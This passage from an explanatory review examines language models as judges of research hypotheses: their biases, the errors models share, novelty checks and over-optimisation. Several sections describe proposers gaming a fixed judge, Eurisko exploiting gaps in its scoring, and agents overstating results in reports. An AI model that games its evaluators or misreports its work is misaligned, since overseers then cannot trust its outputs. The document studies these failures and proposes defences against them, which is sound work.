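Twenty-five experts also tried 45 pairs from their own areas of language research. A majority vote of five experts per pair was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce with so few pairs. The experts still did poorly, since even the best expert on each topic, identified afterwards, averaged only 60 per cent. The system also scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' study, whose results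 it could not have found online.

A much smaller model can learn the same skill, at least within one field. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used public leaderboards to build 11,488 pairs and trained an eight-billion-parameter model. Under the same strict rule, it was right on 77.1 per cent of pairs from language research, the field it had trained on, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. That advantage disappeared on newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where it scored 45.7 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0.

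The models' explanations were less reliable than their choices. Mule and colleagues also rewarded models for reasoning their way to the right answer. One model stopped giving reasons, and another's explanations often cited an idea being more recent as the reason it was better, even when the descriptions contained no dates. Both still chose correctly more than 70 per cent of the time.

Most of the methods in both data sets had worked well enough to be published. A proposer's raw candidates include many that would fail completely, but the published comparisons used to train a judge include few such failures. Mule and colleagues did not test how much their model would help in a system that generates new ideas.

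### Training a proposer on scientific taste

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a proposer using a judge's verdicts. The judge, SciJudge-Qwen3-4B, had learned to recognise ideas with high potential impact. After this training, one proposer beat its original version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons, and a smaller proposer beat its own in 76.5 per cent. Training with an ordinary model as the judge helped significantly less.

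These figures show that the judge's preferences can change what a proposer writes. They don't measure whether the new ideas work, because potential impact is a forecast of how other scientists will respond. Training against any fixed judge also risks over-optimisation.

Running the proposed experiments removes the need to forecast their results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that writes code for its own ideas about training language models, runs the experiments and measures the results. Within ten rounds, evolutionary search found training methods that substantially outperformed standard ones. Reinforcement learning on the same results was less successful. Even with accurate scores, the proposer's ideas became less varied as it settled on simple, safe ones, which raised the average result but not the best one. Few other sciences can run experiments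 this cheaply.

### Is expert opinion a fair standard?

A judge's low correlation with scientists' ratings could mean that the scientists are wrong. In the survey, authors were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. A judge that scored an unfamiliar rival explanation fairly would therefore have agreed less with their ratings. How likely an idea seemed to be true also affected authors' willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as its novelty did, so a system built to match their ratings would tend to favour safe hypotheses.

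Results from AI research strengthen the objection. Experts' scores hardly predicted how Si and colleagues' projects would turn out, and in Wen and colleagues' test, experts did no better than chance. Mathematically complex methods that did not work often misled them.

But noise in the scientists' ratings explains only part of the gap. If the scientists were as consistent as the two experts in *IdeaScientist*, whose scores had a correlation of 0.56, a judge that perfectly matched their consensus would have a correlation of √0.56, or about 0.75, with one scientist's ratings. The best judge in the survey reached less than half of that.

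Unlike the experts in the other studies, the surveyed authors were rating explanations of a puzzle they had already investigated, often with data that bore on the answer, so their ratings of probability deserve more weight than a stranger's. Their ratings of novelty and their willingness to adopt an idea are closer to personal taste. A reward model trained on all these ratings learns both the authors' knowledge and their taste, including their preference for familiar ideas.

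If a judge is meant to choose ideas that a particular scientist will want to read, that scientist's ratings are the right test, and training on such ratings clearly helps. But only results can test whether a judge chooses hypotheses that will survive an experiment. So far, the evidence that models can learn to predict results comes mainly from AI research, where thousands of published comparisons are available for training.

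## Why do plausible but false proposals get through?

Without a test result, a model judge can assess a hypothesis only from its text, and a false hypothesis can sound as plausible as a true one. Most known causes of such errors have a remedy, but none of the remedies works completely.

### Fluent text with the wrong mechanism

Language models learn to predict likely text, so a model that has not learned what causes an effect will often propose a common cause. For example, pumps that expel drugs are a common cause of antibiotic resistance, so a model can easily propose them for the zinc bacteria, and nothing in the wording of that hypothesis shows that the real cause is an enzyme.

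In *CrossTrace*, Bouras (2026) turned 1,389 preprints into short chains of reasoning, each leading from earlier knowledge to the paper's hypothesis, and used them to train small models to propose hypotheses. Bouras then compared 30 of one model's proposals with the original papers. Some replaced the paper's mechanism with a different but plausible one, which was not necessarily wrong, and others gave a more general version of the paper's specific idea. Two model judges gave high scores, 0.97 and 0.89 out of 1, but these were for proposals from another version of the model, so the study does not show that judges rewarded the substituted mechanisms.

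*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that judges favour familiar text. The researchers had four families of open models compare answers to everyday requests, and recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each answer's wording. Judges favoured answers with more probable wording, even after the researchers allowed for quality and length. A wrong explanation in standard phrases probably has the same advantage over a correct but unusual one.

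A judge can also check too little. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes how infeasible scientific claims pass because a model checks the most prominent condition and neglects the rest. With the pump hypothesis, a judge might confirm that such pumps exist without checking whether they need zinc. Attempts to make judges check every condition separately have had mixed results. When GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to mathematics and science questions under stricter instructions, a larger share of its rejections identified the actual error. But training another model on similar examples mainly made it reject more claims, without improving its reasoning.

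### Order, length and authorship

Awuni and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders, and the judge chose a different winner when the order changed in 55.4 per cent of pairs. Random inconsistency cannot explain a rate this high, because a judge that picks a given answer with probability q, whatever the order, reverses its verdict with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50 per cent. Judges chose the answer shown first 78 per cent of the time, and the Gemma judge reversed its verdict in 79 per cent of pairs.

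Running each comparison in both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie removes this bias, but with these judges more than half of the comparisons would end in ties. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Before relying on its own judge, a laboratory can easily measure how often swapping the order reverses the verdict.

Length is another surface cue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models trained on preferences exaggerated simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop the models from over-optimising and may have made the problem worse. This may be because a model prevented from using one cue relies more on others.

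Models also appear to prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that models rated their own texts higher than other texts that people considered equally good. All three models tested could tell their own output from other texts more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, the preference rose or fell in proportion.

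In later tests, difficult questions accounted for most of the effect. A judge that cannot answer a question correctly may also be unable to recognise a correct answer, and will then often vote for a wrong one, whichever model wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies with a control. When the judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. The table shows some of their results.

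| Judge | Task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's equally bad answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended requests | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-ended requests | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5 | 22.9 |

On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining effect was large for some judges.

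Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times over. The same models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. GPT-5.5 gave its own selections 5.78 on average and the others 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and the others 4.35. These gaps mostly reflected real differences between the selections. The judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81 per cent of their ratings on each criterion.

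All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Selections marked "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those marked as another model's work averaged about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. A system that asks a model to review "your hypothesis" applies the label that raises scores, so hiding authorship is an easy and worthwhile precaution.

Judges favour answers from related models even when the author is hidden. Awuni and colleagues compared, for example, the support Gemma's answers received from the Gemma judge with the support they received from the other judges. Every family's answers received more support from the related judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others misleadingly made the Qwen judge look highly biased and the Yi judge unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best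 and Yi's the worst. Allowing for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced the family effect by 61 per cent.

### Errors that models share

A model may accept its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake again when judging, even if it doesn't favor its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how deceptive each model's errors were, the analysis found that judges were still more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves.

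Different models also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the results | Models | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60 | 33 |
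| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42 | 13 |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, an even higher figure. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

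Choosing a judge from another developer removes only a small part of this overlap. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on HELM, being from the same company adds about two percentage points to two models' agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face results, it adds about seven points, and a shared architecture adds about eight. Accuracy matters at least as much on HELM, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agrees with others on errors about five points more often. The best available judges are therefore also the most likely to share a good proposer's mistakes.

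Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of the time. If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

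Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 against 41 per cent). The researchers also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

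These results fit Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that judges from other model families help most. A judge can be useful without being independent, as long as it is less prone to the proposer's errors than the proposer is. Lu and colleagues also found that training Qwen models for reasoning made them accept more of their own wrong answers but judge other families' answers better, which is a reason to pair a reasoning model with a different judge.

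A judge that shares the proposer's errors accepts false proposals, and one weaker than the proposer also rejects true ones. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions it had itself got wrong.

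The best defence is to measure how much the models' errors overlap on questions with known answers, and to choose the judge on that basis rather than by brand. Complex ways of combining votes help little. With Kohli's panel of nine judges, established methods for weighting votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy the panel lost to shared errors, even when those methods had access to the correct answers.

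### Old ideas that look new

A proposal's claim to be new can also be false. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents, assume they were copied, and look for the source. In seven documents, the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. In another five, a large part came from two or three papers. The source papers' authors confirmed these 12 cases, which were 24 per cent of the documents. Including unconfirmed cases, the figure was 36 per cent. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

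Most of the documents came from the system built by Si and colleagues. Reviewers had rated its best ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but had done so without assuming that anything was copied. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its six experts gave high novelty scores to plans from newer systems, but the study did not check for plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi did not examine human proposals in the same way, so their figures do not show that models copy more than people do.

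In the proposing system's own literature check, a model searched an academic database for up to ten rounds, selected the ten most similar papers and compared the proposal with each. The check removed only about 1 per cent of proposals, and all the documents that experts later identified as direct copies had passed it. Such a check can fail because the search misses the source or because the model does not recognise the match. *The Denario project* (2025) describes a research system whose novelty agent concludes that an idea is new if several searches find no relevant paper, so a poor search makes an idea look original.

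Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the second step by itself in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They disguised 95 new papers as proposals, rewriting each in four ways so that at most 2 per cent of a copy's six-word sequences matched the original. They then placed each original in a pool of up to 20 papers. A good check should reject these copies but accept ideas that researchers later published. Of the seven existing checks, those that rejected the most copies also tended to reject the most ideas that were later published.

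Their own method, ClaimNov, works on separate claims:

1. A model extracts up to four claims from the proposal, each about the problem, method, resources or results.
2. Software finds similar claims in earlier papers.
3. The model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete).
4. A stronger model reads all the matches and decides whether to reject the proposal.

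ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers (97 per cent) and named the right source for all but one of the 367. It rejected only 1.5 per cent of 400 ideas that later papers had partly realised. Judging claims separately also helps with proposals that are partly new, as most good research is. When the researchers inserted one old contribution into each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov kept 91 of the ideas, while the best existing check kept 76.

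The final reading matters because the numerical score can be misleading. ClaimNov averages the ratings of a claim's matches, giving each match half the weight of the one before. If one paper covers a claim completely and the other nine matches are unrelated, the claim still gets a novelty score of 0.5.

The test did not measure how well ClaimNov would search the whole literature, because the source was already in such a small pool. If a search finds the right paper 30 per cent of the time, a check that then recognises 97 per cent of copies will catch only 29 per cent overall. Improving the search is probably more urgent than improving the check, especially for results in old papers or under different names, such as the earlier solutions to Erdős problems that Aletheia missed.

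### Selecting too hard on one score

Over-optimisation can turn a judge's small faults into large ones. Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings for every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its preferences to act as judges. As they optimised harder for a judge's score, through selection or training, the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

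They described the rise and fall with a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's new answers and the proposer's original ones. If R is the improvement in true quality, the fitted curves are:

choosing the best of N: R = d(α − βd)

training the proposer: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the judge's errors offset it. Their values depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. With selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With training, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

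For selection, d² is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the distance d grows slowly as the number of candidates N increases. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates | Distance d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Answer quality peaks at about 150 candidates, and picking from ten thousand gives a worse answer than picking from ten. Training can move a proposer much further from its original answers than picking among candidates can, because training repeatedly changes what the proposer writes.

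*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the training curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. A laboratory therefore has to measure when its judge starts to fail, rather than calculate it from its data.

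Stronger judges can choose among more candidates before they become unreliable. Reddy and Karmakar had model judges choose among programs written by another model, then ran the programs. As the number of candidates grew, the weaker judge's choices became less reliable, while a stronger judge's held up significantly better. Over-optimisation can happen without any attempt to deceive the judge if there are enough candidates. Prompting a model to deceive the judge did not raise the scores the judge gave, but picking from honest attempts produced cases in which the judge's score exceeded the real one by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

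Training against a fixed judge did more damage. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, the reward model's scores rose while the programs' real performance fell by 90 per cent. When they regularly retrained the reward model on real results for a tenth of the programs, performance was six times as high as with the fixed one. Retraining on a model judge's judgments instead of real results, at the same cost, worked less well.

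Testing the programs that the judge currently favoured was about ten times as useful for correcting it as testing random ones. A laboratory that wants to improve its judge should therefore test the top-ranked hypotheses, but it still needs to test some random ones to measure how much the judge contributes.

Some proposers adapt to their judge's weaknesses. In a simpler experiment by Reddy and Karmakar, a search aimed at a fixed judge's errors produced programs that the judge scored about 0.27 too high. Retraining the judge on real results reduced the error to nearly zero, even when the search took the retraining into account. Scoring programs can also be exploited if they omit a rule. Eurisko exploited such gaps in a wargame's rulebook and in its own scoring. A second scoring program, written separately and run on new inputs, can catch these exploits unless it omits the same rule.

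### Stored errors and overstated reports

In a system that saves accepted ideas for reuse, such as the daydreaming loop, one error can spoil many later ideas. Suppose each new idea builds on two saved ones, and when both are true, 90 per cent of the accepted ideas built on them are true. Suppose also that an idea built on a false one is always false and that the judge never detects this. If the system starts from true facts, 90 per cent of the first generation of ideas are true, then 73 per cent of the second, 48 per cent of the third and 21 per cent of the fourth.

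Real systems may do better, because building on a false idea sometimes leads to a contradiction that the judge can detect. Recording which ideas depend on which also helps, because when one fails, the software can remove everything built on it. But this works only if somebody eventually tests the stored ideas.

Checking can easily fall behind the production of new results. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a research topic, papers and tools, and told them to keep making progress. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 per cent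 of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

A reviewer who has only the final report may be misled even if the experiments were sound. Suppose an agent tests a drug on five cell types, finds a small effect in one, and reports that the drug works. A judge that ranked reports by their stated conclusions would rank this one too high.

The remedy is to give the judge the data and code, and have separate software recompute the main results. This exposes wrong numbers and unsupported conclusions, but it doesn't reveal experiments that the proposer ran but did not report, unless the system automatically records every run.

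### Combining the remedies

A second check helps only if it rejects wrong candidates that passed the first. In the zinc example, the judge accepted 25 candidates, six right and 19 wrong. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how different second checks would change that shortlist.

| Second check | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Expected precision of the new shortlist |
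|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24% |
| Judge with nearly the same blind spots | 90% | 90% | 24% |
| Judge with independent errors | 60% | 10% | 65% |
| Judge with literature search or code | 90% | 20% | 59% |

The independent judge gives the highest precision but discards 40 per cent of the correct candidates. The evidence on shared errors also suggests that such a judge would be hard to find among current models. Search and code are more practical because they give the judge information the proposer may not have had. They work best for specific questions, such as whether a paper has already reported the idea or whether a calculation gives the stated number.

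These checks take more work than asking another model, so some systems use them selectively. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that runs a logic solver when five models split three to two. That saves computing but leaves unanimous mistakes unchecked, and the unanimous verdicts of Kohli's panel were wrong 9 per cent of the time. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this weakness by estimating when judges are likely to accept the same false claim and checking the claims they accept in those cases against sources. For expensive experiments, checking every candidate on the final shortlist is safer still.

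Asking a judge to refute a hypothesis can expose conditions that a general review would miss, but it can also produce invented objections. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore used a second judge to check the first one's criticisms. The most useful objections lead to a test, such as measuring whether the bacteria destroy the antibiotic.

Results that played no part in proposing, training or selection give the best warning of over-optimisation. If the judge's scores keep rising while results on these held-out tests do not, the search should stop. People need to look at the results, because an automatic alarm that Reddy and Karmakar designed to detect this divergence failed its first test. Held-out tests become less useful once a team uses them to choose between versions of a system, because they are then part of the selection. Adding past results to the judge's prompt does not replace retraining it,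 and in one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments it made the judge's errors worse.

Finally, a system should be able to return nothing, but allowing this has little effect unless the judge's false positive rate is very low. If all 200 zinc candidates were wrong, a judge with a false positive rate of 10 per cent would accept about 20 of them, and the chance of its rejecting all 200 would be less than one in a billion. The rate would have to be about 0.35 per cent for a 50 per cent chance of returning nothing, and about 0.026 per cent, or one wrong candidate in 3,900, for a 95 per cent chance.

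A model judge that strict would probably reject most of the right candidates too, so deciding to return nothing usually requires a test outside the model. If a laboratory can't afford such a test, it can run the judge on hypotheses that experiments have already refuted, and raise the pass mark until the judge rejects nearly all of them. This protects only against errors like those in the refuted set, and the judge may reject published failures only because they were in its training data.
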